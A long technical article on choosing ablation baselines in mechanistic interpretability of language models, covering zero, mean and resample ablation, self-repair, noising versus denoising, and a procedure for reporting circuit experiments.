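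The mean-ablation result may also be flawed, because the mean was taken over the same 2,000 sequences, all of which contain a repetition. If head 3 signals that something has been repeated, its average may still carry that signal, just as a mean over ordinary indirect object prompts preserves the fact that a name occurs twice. Mean ablation would then hide a real contribution. Taking the mean over sequences without a repetition would test this.

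The evidence comes from one person's post, which was not peer reviewed and covers one layer of one model, and the percentages come from a single run. The author retrained the autoencoder with two other random seeds and found similar features under different index numbers, but did not try resampling. The author also notes that mean ablation may have had no effect because many heads each contribute a little or because backup heads take over, and favours the first explanation with about 60% confidence.

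### Off-distribution damage

A replacement can do damage simply because later layers rarely or never receive such an input. One measurable symptom is a change in the length of the residual stream, since normalisation divides by that length. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, work out what this does to the right answer's logit when no later component responds to the ablation. Let $L$ be the original logit, $\Delta D$ the change in the head's own contribution to it, and $S$ and $S'$ the normalisation divisors before and after ablation. The logit changes by

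$$\left(\frac{S}{S'}-1\right)L + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta D.$$

Suppose the right answer's logit is 15, the head contributes 0.2 to it, and zeroing the head makes $S/S' = 1.02$. The logit then changes by $0.02 \times 15 - 1.02 \times 0.2 \approx +0.10$, so it rises even though the head's contribution was positive.

Rushing and Nanda measured how the normalisation divisor changed when they ablated one head in the last layer of Pythia-160m, using the 2% of tokens where the head contributed most to the right answer. The divisor shrank on 90.7% of these tokens under resampling, 98.8% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation. For another head in the same layer, zero ablation sometimes raised the right answer's logit even when the head supported that answer. Repeating the ablations with the divisors held at their original values can show how much of a disagreement comes from normalisation.

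Activations can become abnormal in respects other than length, so a more general control is to apply the same ablation to other components. The syntactic-agreement study did this with random units.

| Replacement | Accuracy lost, selected units | Accuracy lost, random units |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 7.61 points | 1.68 points |
| Mean | 7.88 points | 5.82 points |

The selected units look equally important under both replacements, but much of the damage under the mean also occurs when random units are replaced. The figures are averages over seven models. In the five models where $m$ was almost zero, the two replacements should affect random units about equally, so the other two models would have to account for the whole increase, which works out to 14 or 15 extra points each.

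Huang tested GPT-2 small on prompts that repeat a sequence of random words but leave out the last one, following the pattern "one two three four. one two three". The score was the log-probability of the missing word. Huang zeroed each head on 100 prompts, selected the five with the largest effects, and measured their effects again on 100 new prompts. Huang then compared these five with 1,000 random sets of five heads, and with another 1,000 random sets from the same layers as the selected five.

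| Heads | Average drop in log-probability per head | Middle 90% of random sets |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen five | 0.412 | |
| Random | 0.029 | −0.033 to 0.113 |
| Random, same layers | 0.051 | 0.001 to 0.098 |

Both controls reuse effects that Huang had already measured for single heads, so even 1,000 sets need no further runs of the model. Repeated measurements are worthwhile because the effect of removing random heads can vary widely. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, the drop in the mathematics score from removing five random heads had a standard deviation of 5.8 points, almost as large as the average drop.

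The chosen heads had a clearly larger effect than the controls, but much of that effect wasn't specific to copying. Zeroing them lowered the log-probability on arithmetic by about 0.273, two thirds of the drop on the copying task. The drops on the two tasks differed by 0.139, and about 8% of the random sets showed a difference at least as large. In a rerun with 500 prompts, the difference shrank to 0.056, and 27% of random sets matched or exceeded it.

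Four of the five heads are in the first two layers, where losing a constant could disturb almost everything that follows. Huang used only zero ablation, so the data can't separate the effect of losing a constant from other off-distribution damage. Repeating the controls with mean ablation would help, as would choosing random heads with mean vectors of similar length.

Some researchers accept off-distribution damage and limit their conclusions accordingly. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (Roll, Kries and colleagues, 2026) zeroes random subsets of a model's weights, rather than its activations, and compares the faulty text with speech from people with brain damage. It treats each lesion as a stress test, which doesn't reveal what the damaged part normally does. Setting the weights to their average instead gave similar results, but this may be a weak check on the choice of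 baseline, because positive and negative weights tend to cancel and the average is usually close to zero.

### A misleading signal from the resampled input

If resampling does more damage than mean ablation, the donor prompt may be supplying a wrong answer. The result from a single donor can also be far from the average by chance. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) ablated layers of a 7-billion-parameter language model using replacement activations from 15 other prompts. The ablated layer's contribution to the answer fell to about zero on average, but it varied substantially between donors. With 15 independent donors, the standard error of the average is $1/\sqrt{15}$, or about 26%, of the standard deviation between single donors.

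More donors reduce the noise but not the damage that misleading signals do on average. One can estimate that damage by using the same donors in two ways:

1. Run the model once for each donor's output and average the resulting logit differences.
2. Average the donors' outputs first, then run the model once with that average.

In a linear model, mean ablation gives the same result as resample ablation averaged over donors, as the earlier analysis of the logit difference implies. If the two results differ, the later layers are responding nonlinearly to the individual donor activations, to the unusual average activation, or to both.

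The model's new predictions can help to show whether the donor prompts are inserting wrong answers or the ablation is removing information about the right one. Suppose we replace a head's output on the John-and-Mary prompt with its output on the prompt about Gary and Nora. If "Gary" or "Nora" becomes more likely, and other donors promote their own names too, the donors are inserting wrong answers. If the probability spreads over many names regardless of the donor, the loss of information about "Mary" is a better explanation.

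The problem should be smaller with unrelated donors. Rushing and Nanda resampled heads from general text and found that the replacement usually contributed almost nothing to the right answer's logit. The replacement could still disturb later layers, because unrelated text may differ in grammar and topic.

### Self-repair

Self-repair can make an important component look unimportant under every baseline. It can also make baselines disagree, if the model compensates more for one replacement than for another. The best-known example of self-repair is the Backup Name Mover Heads in GPT-2 small.

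McGrath and colleagues found similar behaviour in whole layers, using prompts about facts such as which sport Honus Wagner played. They compared each layer's direct contribution to the answer's score with how far the score fell when they ablated the layer. The score should fall by at least the direct contribution, because ablation can also disrupt later layers. In most layers it fell by less. In their examples, another attention layer downstream contributed more after the ablation, and later MLPs that normally lower the answer's score lowered it less. They named this compensation the Hydra effect.

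Rushing and Nanda looked for the same kind of compensation after ablating single attention heads. They define self-repair as the change in the correct answer's logit minus the change in the head's direct contribution. If ablating a head removes its direct contribution of 0.5 but lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is $-0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$, or 60% of the contribution.

In one study, researchers resampled heads in several models on general text to measure self-repair, the compensation by other components for an ablated head. The amount varied too widely between heads to fit a simple rule, such as 70% compensation for every late-layer head, and it varied between tokens for the same head. Sometimes the compensation exceeded the head's original contribution, so the ablation improved the prediction. Normalisation alone, which responds differently to each baseline, may account for 30% of self-repair.

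#### Ranking heads after the main ones are gone

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, look for backups by ablating every head twice, once in the intact model and once after removing a known group of heads. A backup should matter much more the second time. If $S$ is the known group, $u$ the head under test and $z_A$ the model's logits with the heads in $A$ ablated, the score is

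$$\mathcal{E}(z_S - z_{S\cup\{u\}}) - \mathcal{E}(z_\emptyset - z_{\{u\}}).$$

Here $\mathcal{E}$ measures the size of a change in the logits. It is the variance of the change across possible next tokens, weighted by the intact model's probabilities and averaged over prompts.

Gong and colleagues tested the method on indirect objects in GPT-2 small, with the three Name Movers as the known group. Removing these heads reduced the model's preference for the right name only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of the eight documented backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. They then ranked the other 141 heads using four kinds of replacement, including random values with the same mean and spread as the head's real output.

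| Ranking method | Zero | Mean | Resample | Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ablating each head once | 0.603 | 0.753 | 0.691 | 0.699 |
| Conditional co-ablation | 0.941 | 0.974 | 0.961 | 0.963 |

These numbers are areas under the ROC curve, not accuracy or faithfulness scores. Each is the fraction of pairs, made up of one documented backup head and one other head, in which the backup ranks higher, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. The 8 backups and 133 other heads form 1,064 pairs. Under zero ablation, the single-head ranking orders about 642 of them correctly and the conditional ranking about 1,001.

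The gap between the best and worst baseline shrinks from 0.150 to 0.033. Self-repair may therefore explain much of the disagreement about these heads, though scores close to 1 also have less room to differ. The four baselines are also more alike than they sound, because Gong and colleagues drew one replacement per head for resampling and noise and kept it fixed. Each head therefore seems to have received the same vector on every prompt. The experiment doesn't test resampling with a new donor for each prompt.

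They also checked whether removing any three heads would expose the backups. From 5,000 random sets of three, they picked the 16 that best matched the Name Movers in depth, in damage to the task and in effect on the output. Removing these sets instead gave a score of only 0.40. Holding the normalisation divisors fixed raised the score for the real Name Movers from 0.941 to 0.983, so normalisation doesn't explain why the method works.

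Despite its high score, the method places only four of the eight backups among its top eight heads. A simpler method, which looks for heads whose activity rises and falls with the Name Movers', scores 0.93 without ablating anything. The reference labels also favour the conditional method, because Wang and colleagues identified the backups by removing the Name Movers.

#### Testing for backups by joint ablation

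When the possible backups are known, the simplest control is to ablate them together with the main component. If this does more damage than the sum of the separate ablations, the components may be compensating for each other. Ablating the three Name Movers and eight backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

The result of joint ablation depends on the score. Suppose two components each add a constant 5 to the output and neither responds to the other. Zeroing one gives a squared change of 25, and zeroing both gives 100, which is twice the sum of the separate effects even though there is no self-repair. The output itself drops by 5 for each and 10 for both, so the separate effects add up to the joint effect. Joint ablation should therefore use a signed score such as the logit difference, and mean ablation is safer than zero ablation if the constants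 are large.

Running a circuit alone is a less reliable way to look for backups. Nur'aini and colleagues found sets of heads that kept much of the accuracy when everything else was set to zero, but removing those heads did little harm. They point out that such heads may be redundant, or that zeroing the others may have removed heads that interfered with the task. Adding the zeroed heads back would lower accuracy if they interfered, but change little if they were redundant.

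## What practitioners recommend, and a procedure to follow

A well-chosen experiment can prevent many of these disagreements. In most situations, Heimersheim and Nanda prefer to patch activations between two prompts rather than ablate with zeros or means. They consider mean ablation only slightly more principled than zero ablation, since zero has no special meaning for a network.

### Corrupted prompts instead of zeros or means

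Their main reason is that patching between two similar prompts controls for what the prompts have in common. A model should complete "Angela Merkel is the leader of" with "Germany" and "Joe Biden is the leader of" with "America". Zeroing a component could damage anything the model needs for the first sentence, including English grammar, the meaning of "leader" and the expectation that a country comes next. Patching between the two sentences leaves these intact and finds only the components that respond to the change of person. Heimersheim and Nanda add that activations from a real prompt tend to keep the model closer to its normal state, although Li and Janson doubt that any common baseline has much of an advantage here.

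How much the prompts should differ depends on the purpose. When exploring, an experimenter patches one component at a time to learn what each one tracks, so a narrow change works best. If the two prompts differ in everything, overwriting almost any component of a clean run does damage, and restoring a single component of a corrupted run rarely helps because everything else is still wrong.

To confirm a finished circuit, Heimersheim and Nanda recommend a wide change, which varies everything the circuit is supposed to handle. The experimenter replaces all the components outside the circuit and checks that the behaviour survives. For the John-and-Mary prompt, changing "John gave" to "Mary gave" works well for exploration, but three unrelated names are better for confirmation. Gao and colleagues kept variable names the same within each pair, and their case shows what can go wrong when researchers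 use a narrow change to choose the final circuit.

Some practitioners also suggest working from coarse to fine, first patching the whole residual stream at one layer and position, then single heads and MLPs, and finally the connections between them.

### Noising and denoising

Noising a component tests whether the behaviour needs it, and denoising tests whether restoring it is enough to bring the behaviour back. To show that the two tests can give different results, Heimersheim and Nanda imagine two components, A and B, that feed a third, C, which alone affects the output. A and B are each 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run.

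| How C combines its inputs | Noise A alone (A = 0, B = 1) | Denoise A alone (A = 1, B = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| A AND B | C = 0, the behaviour breaks | C = 0, no change |
| A OR B | C = 1, no change | C = 1, the behaviour returns |

By symmetry, the same holds for B. Noising therefore finds both inputs of an AND gate and neither input of an OR gate, and denoising does the reverse.

Their longer example is an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head in the first layer copies "Nobel" onto the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer combines the two words and raises the score for "Prize". With random words as the corrupted prompt, noising finds the head, the neuron and both word embeddings. Denoising one component at a time finds only the neuron, because its clean value already combines both words. Restoring the head alone isn't enough, since the neuron then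 receives "Nobel" with a wrong second word. So when denoising finds a late component, the earlier ones may matter just as much.

Backup heads behave like the second input of an OR gate, which is why ablating a Name Mover Head has so little effect. Zero and mean ablation damage a clean run, as noising does, so switching between baselines won't reveal an OR gate. Denoising, which restores clean activations in a corrupted run, can reveal one.

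Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, turn this into a search method. They add a third type of connection, the ADDER, in which each input contributes its own share. They then search for one circuit by noising and another by denoising, and compare the two. Edges found only in the noising circuit belong to AND gates, edges found only in the denoising circuit belong to OR gates, and edges found in both belong to ADDERs. They report that OR gates typically join backup paths for the same function, while AND gates often join different functions that the task needs.

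Comparing the noising and denoising circuits requires equally strict thresholds for both searches. Suppose an ADDER edge changes the output by 0.3 whether it is noised or denoised. If the noising search keeps edges above 0.2 and the denoising search keeps edges above 0.4, only the noising circuit contains the edge, and the method mislabels it as part of an AND gate. Chen and colleagues propose a misalignment score to detect this.

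OR gates also affect searches such as ACDC that ablate edges one after another. If the search tests the edge from A first, ablating it changes nothing, so the search removes it and the edge from B becomes essential. The finished circuit therefore contains only the edge that the search tested second. This circuit can score well when it runs alone, but removing it from the intact model may do little damage because the other path is still there.

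### How to corrupt a prompt, and which score to use

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared two ways of corrupting a prompt. Token replacement swaps the key words for similar ones, such as "The Eiffel Tower" for "The Colosseum". Gaussian noise adds random numbers to the key words' vectors, with a standard deviation three times that of the token vectors. They denoised in every experiment, copying clean activations into the corrupted run.

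In one experiment on GPT-2 small, the second mention of the repeated name was corrupted in 500 indirect object prompts, and attention heads were restored one at a time. A head counted as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean effect across heads.

| Corruption | Score | Heads that help | Heads that hurt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token replacement | logit difference | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7, 11.10 |
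| Token replacement | probability | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7 |
| Gaussian noise | logit difference | 3.0, 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7, 11.10 |
| Gaussian noise | probability | 3.0, 5.5, 7.9, 8.6 | 0.10, 10.7, 11.10 |

The entry for head 0.10 is suspicious because the head appears to hurt here, while Wang and colleagues found that it helps by detecting the repeated name. It is in the first layer and receives the noisy vector directly, so Zhang and Nanda suspect that the noise disrupts it. Noise also changes the attention of the Name Mover Heads. On clean prompts, they give the right name an average of 0.58 of their attention. Token replacement preserves this pattern with the names exchanged, but noise splits their attention between the two names, at 0.26 and 0.21. Restoring the S-Inhibition Heads recovered the full logit difference after token replacement but only about half of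 it after noise.

Noise also changed the results for factual recall in GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters). With 145 pairs of prompts, Zhang and Nanda restored five neighbouring MLP layers at a time at the last token of the subject. Noise produced a clear peak around layer 16, which earlier work had taken as a sign that the model retrieves facts there. The peak was barely visible with token replacement. Across different numbers of restored layers, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with token replacement.

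However, on addition and subtraction in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, token replacement gave a sharper peak than noise, by up to a factor of four. On multiplication, the two methods nearly agreed. Zhang and Nanda recommend token replacement because it produces an ordinary prompt, but they call their evidence for off-distribution damage tentative. They didn't test noising, so these results don't show which corruption gives better replacements in a clean run.

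The choice of which word to corrupt mattered as much as the choice of how to corrupt it. The heads in the table include only one of the three Name Movers, 9.9. When Zhang and Nanda instead replaced the first two names with random ones and left the third unchanged, they identified all three Name Movers using the logit difference, but none of the S-Inhibition Heads.

They argue against using probability as the score because it leaves little room to detect harmful heads. Token replacement lowers the right name's average probability to 0.03, so restoring a harmful head can lower it by at most another 0.03. Head 11.10 scored $-0.022$, which fell short of the detection cutoff of $-0.027$. With three unrelated names, the probability starts at 0.0005, and scoring by probability missed both harmful heads, while scoring by logit difference found them.

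Heimersheim and Nanda also trust the logit difference most, but warn that it can mislead in denoising. The corrupted run favours the wrong answer, so damage that brings the two logits closer together looks like recovery. If the correct answer is "Mary", with a logit of 1, and "John" has a logit of 4, a patch that halves every logit raises the difference from $-3$ to $-1.5$ without supplying any information about Mary. They recommend checking the two logits separately and computing several scores, since this takes little compute compared with running the model.

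### Six choices that define an ablation

Choosing the prompts and score does not fully specify the ablation. Miller and colleagues describe an ablation by six choices. The last column lists the choices Wang and colleagues made in the test that produced their 87%.

| Choice | Options | Wang and colleagues' test |
|---|---|---|
| Granularity | layers, heads and MLPs, neurons, learned features | heads |
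| Component type | nodes, edges, whole paths from input to output | nodes |
| Value | zero, mean, resample, noise | mean |
| Token positions | all, or only those the circuit specifies | specific |
| Direction | damage a clean run, or restore a corrupted one | damage a clean run |
| Set | the circuit, or everything else | everything else |

Researchers can ablate or restore components, and can do either to the circuit or to everything else, which gives four tests. In a clean run, ablating the circuit should destroy the behaviour, and ablating everything else should preserve it. In a corrupted run, restoring the circuit should bring the behaviour back, and restoring everything else should not.

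Two of these tests check whether the circuit is enough, but one is stricter. If an experimenter restores the circuit's components in a corrupted run, clean information can also reach the output along connections the circuit doesn't list. The stricter test blocks those connections by ablating every edge outside the circuit in a clean run.

Miller and colleagues conclude that a set of prompts has no single best circuit until someone specifies the ablation, because the ablation helps define the task. Their one firm rule is that the test should match the claim. Researchers who describe a circuit as a set of edges should ablate edges, and if they specify token positions, they should ablate by position.

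The conclusion is right for X-Proportion, where deciding whether to count the positions means deciding what the task is, but it explains less of what happens in language models. On the indirect object task, Li and Janson found about nine times as much loss with random donor prompts as with paired ones. Random donors lose the sentence template, which is arguably a change of task, but some of the extra loss probably comes from clashing activations. Treating every difference between baselines as a difference in task would hide this damage.

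### Is mean ablation only a cheap substitute for resampling?

When Miller and colleagues summarised their paper in a forum post, a commenter asked whether anyone would want mean ablation except as an approximation to resample ablation that takes less compute. Miller's team replied that resampling takes no more compute, since both methods overwrite activations with other values. They also saw resampling's push towards a particular wrong output as a reason to prefer the mean.

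Their post has an example from Pythia-2.8b, where earlier work had located the part of the model that recalls which of three sports a famous athlete plays. Mean ablation gives 33% accuracy, which is chance. Resampling gives 0%, because the donor makes the model name a different sport.

The commenter then explained that the comparison was with a more expensive procedure that runs the model on every possible donor. Write $x$ for the activations under study, $y$ for the ones the experimenter replaces, and $f$ for the model's output. The three procedures compute

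$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{mean ablation:}\quad & f(x, \mathbb{E}[y]),\\
\text{one donor:}\quad & f(x, y'),\\
\text{all donors:}\quad & \mathbb{E}_y[f(x, y)].
\end{aligned}
$$

On the commenter's view, mean ablation and a single resample are both cheap approximations to the average over all donors.

The disagreement is partly about what to average. Averaging the losses over all donors keeps the push towards wrong answers, and in the network that adds modulo 113 it gives the minimum of 19.8. Averaging the probabilities before computing the loss removes that push, because every answer then gets about $1/113$, and the loss is 4.73, the same as with mean ablation.

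In the sports example, resampling can score 0% only because each prompt is paired with a donor that has a different answer. If the three sports were equally common and the donors independent, a donor would share the athlete's sport a third of the time, and resampling would also score about 33%.

The post also reports that a mean over about four prompts is enough to reproduce the 87% for the indirect object circuit. Miller and colleagues hypothesise that the circuit scores higher with larger samples because a noisy mean pushes the model towards particular wrong names, but the normalisation effect described earlier would produce the same trend.

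The commenter also suggested using zero ablation to study how to reproduce a behaviour from scratch, with nothing supplied from outside the circuit. In another reply, Miller and colleagues agreed that a mean over general text should work just as well.

### A six-step procedure

The advice so far suggests a main baseline for each kind of question and a second one that would expose its likeliest error.

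| Question | Main baseline | Second baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Which components carry the difference between two prompts? | resample from the paired prompt | resample from several unrelated prompts |
| Is this circuit enough, given the kind of answer required? | mean for each position over task prompts | resample from unrelated prompts of the same form |
| Is this circuit enough from scratch? | zero | mean over general text |
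| Can the model do without this component entirely? | zero | mean |

1. **State the question.** This includes what the rest of the model may supply for free, such as grammar or the fact that a name comes next.

2. **Fix the reference distribution before seeing any results.** *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) is a good model here. It takes its means at each token position from a large set of arithmetic problems that doesn't overlap with the test problems.

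3. **Choose the main baseline and the score.** Where it matters whether several components back each other up, plan a denoising run too.

4. **Repeat the main result with the second baseline.** Agreement can be quick to establish. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studies prompts whose worked examples give sums that are one too high. Ablating the heads that add the extra one lowered accuracy on this task to 0% and raised accuracy on ordinary addition to 100%, whether the replacement was zero, a mean or a value matched to the individual problem. But the unary string operations in the network that Mondorf and colleagues trained show that agreement on one group of tasks doesn't guarantee it on the next. The 2026 forum post on the induction feature, *Zero and mean ablation disagree about which head drives this*, recommends at least checking any result from zero ablation with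 a mean.

5. **Run controls.** These should include random components from the same layers, and joint ablation where backups are likely.

6. **Report every choice,** along with the results from both baselines.

The controls can change a conclusion. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) ablated the five heads that seemed most relevant to continuing ordered sequences in OLMo 1B, a language model. Accuracy fell by 80.5 percentage points, but ablating random heads from the same layer lowered it by 40.7 points. All five heads were in the first layer, where damage affects every later layer. In Pythia-1b the corresponding drops were 38.1 and 3.4 points, so nearly all the damage was specific to the chosen heads.

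Comparing the selected heads with random heads doesn't control for the selection process, because a search that tries many combinations will find some that look good by chance. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) addresses this by exchanging the labels within each pair of prompts and repeating the entire selection. If the heads selected with exchanged labels score as well as the original ones, the selection process could have produced the effect. Passing this test doesn't show that the chosen set is unique or minimal.

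A commenter on *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* warns that a circuit search that ablates thousands of components at once can get almost any result from very few nodes, because it can ablate important components whose effects happen to cancel. The commenter recommends ablating stochastically. One way is to keep the circuit intact and ablate random halves of everything else. If the rest of the model doesn't matter, every half should give the same result.

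It is also worth scoring an empty circuit. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* measures faithfulness as

$$\frac{s_{\text{circuit}} - s_{\text{ablated}}}{s_{\text{full}} - s_{\text{ablated}}},$$

where $s$ is the model's score for the right answer and $s_{\text{ablated}}$ comes from ablating every head and MLP neuron. When the researchers test a circuit, they leave all the heads and the first 16 layers running. A circuit with no neurons in it could therefore score above zero, and only the excess over that score is due to the chosen neurons.

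### The procedure for modular addition

Suppose we want to know whether the network that adds modulo 113 needs its MLP's output at the "=" position. We are testing for information about the two numbers, so a constant doesn't count. We have to specify this because the path around the attention heads carries only a constant, yet it looks indispensable under zero ablation.

**The reference distribution takes one line.** It is all 12,769 inputs, so there is no template or sample size to choose.

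**Choosing donors is also quick.** The experimenter can draw them at random, and needs to design corrupted prompts only to separate, for example, the effect of the first number from that of the second.

The main run uses mean ablation. If the MLP carries the sum, the network should perform about as well with the MLP ablated as it would by guessing uniformly. Resample ablation should give similar accuracy but a much higher loss.

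A second baseline is unnecessary for a key frequency in the logits, because zero and mean ablation are the same operation there. For the MLP, zero ablation is also worth running, because the neurons' positive averages may not cancel exactly. This takes one more pass over the inputs.

**Knowing the algorithm makes most of the controls unnecessary.** The algorithm predicts the result of each ablation in advance, and checking those predictions is a stricter test than comparing with random components. A newly trained network whose algorithm is unknown still needs that comparison. Joint ablation is necessary either way, because one key frequency can keep accuracy high while another is missing.

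### The procedure for copying in Pythia-160m

None of these shortcuts is safe for a language model, even on a task as formal as copying. An example is testing whether a circuit found by ACDC in Pythia-160m is enough to do the copying in Bayat Makou and colleagues' 21-token sequences, which end by repeating their first five words.

The rest of the model may carry information about the prompt's layout and its use of random words, but it shouldn't carry the information that the opening words are repeated at the end. The reference distribution is therefore sequences of the same length, with words of similar frequency, that end in five new words. The search, the means and the test should each use a separate set of sequences.

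Narrow pairs are suitable for exploring, but one kind isn't enough. Bayat Makou and colleagues change the last five words, which traces how the model detects the repetition. A second kind could trace how the model carries the target to the end by keeping the repetition and changing only the target. For example, "lamp river stone cloud paper lamp river" becomes "lamp river glass cloud paper lamp river". An edge that matters in either search belongs in the candidate circuit. Denoising with the same pairs can then reveal backups.

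To confirm the circuit, the experimenter ablates every edge outside it, at all positions, in clean runs on new sequences. The baselines suggested in the table of questions are the mean for each position, then activations resampled from unrelated sequences. The experimenter should increase the number of sequences used to compute the mean, for example from 50 to 100 to 200, until the score stops changing.

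High scores under both baselines would support the claim that the circuit is enough. If both scores are low, the search has probably missed edges that matter. If only the mean baseline gives a low score, the average activations are a likely cause, since many components may never produce them.

This task has no natural wrong answer, so a suitable logit difference is the target's logit minus the average logit of the ten distractor words. Accuracy can be reported alongside it.

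Comparing circuits found with different baselines needs care, because small changes to the prompts greatly alter the circuit that a search finds in this model. When Bayat Makou and colleagues removed the ten distractors, the search returned 1,498 edges instead of 1,392, and the two circuits had an overlap of 0.539. Changing the frequency of the words gave an overlap of 0.557. An overlap of about 0.55 between circuits found with two baselines would therefore be similar to what prompt changes alone produce, so it also helps to run each circuit under the other's baseline.

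The controls are random sets of edges with the same number in each layer as the circuit, and the random halves described above. The experimenter should also look at the prompts where the circuit does worst. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) searched for the inputs on which three published circuits diverged most from the full model under resample ablation. The indirect object and Python documentation circuits failed even on ordinary prompts from their own tasks.

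### What to report

Another researcher should be able to repeat the ablation from the description alone. The table gives the entries for the two examples.

| Item | Modular addition | Copying in Pythia-160m |
|---|---|---|
| Question | does the network need the MLP to add? | is the circuit enough to continue the sequence? |
| Granularity and component type | one MLP, as a node | heads and MLPs, by edge |
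| Main and second baseline | mean, then zero; resampling as a further check | mean for each position, then unrelated donors |
| Reference distribution | all 12,769 inputs | sequences without repetition, with their number and word frequencies |
| Token positions | "=" only | all |
| Direction and set | damage a clean run; ablate the MLP | damage a clean run; ablate everything outside the circuit |
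| Score | accuracy and loss | logit difference and accuracy, averaged over prompts |
| Spread | none for zero and mean, since the inputs are complete | middle half of the prompts, worst prompts, repeated searches |
| Controls | predictions from the known algorithm; joint ablation of frequencies | random edges, random halves, joint ablation of backups |
| Search settings | none | ACDC and its threshold |

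Any adjustment to the output after the ablation belongs in the report too. For example, Gao and colleagues rescale and shift each pruned model's final logits because pruning leaves the model badly calibrated, though they say it's unclear whether this adjustment is principled.

Publishing the code matters because the settings can be misleading. Miller and colleagues noticed that the public code for the indirect object circuit splits the prompts used to compute the mean among all 15 templates, so a setting of 100 prompts would leave fewer than seven per template. They think this probably explains why the original means came from so few examples, although Wang and colleagues used a different codebase for their experiments.
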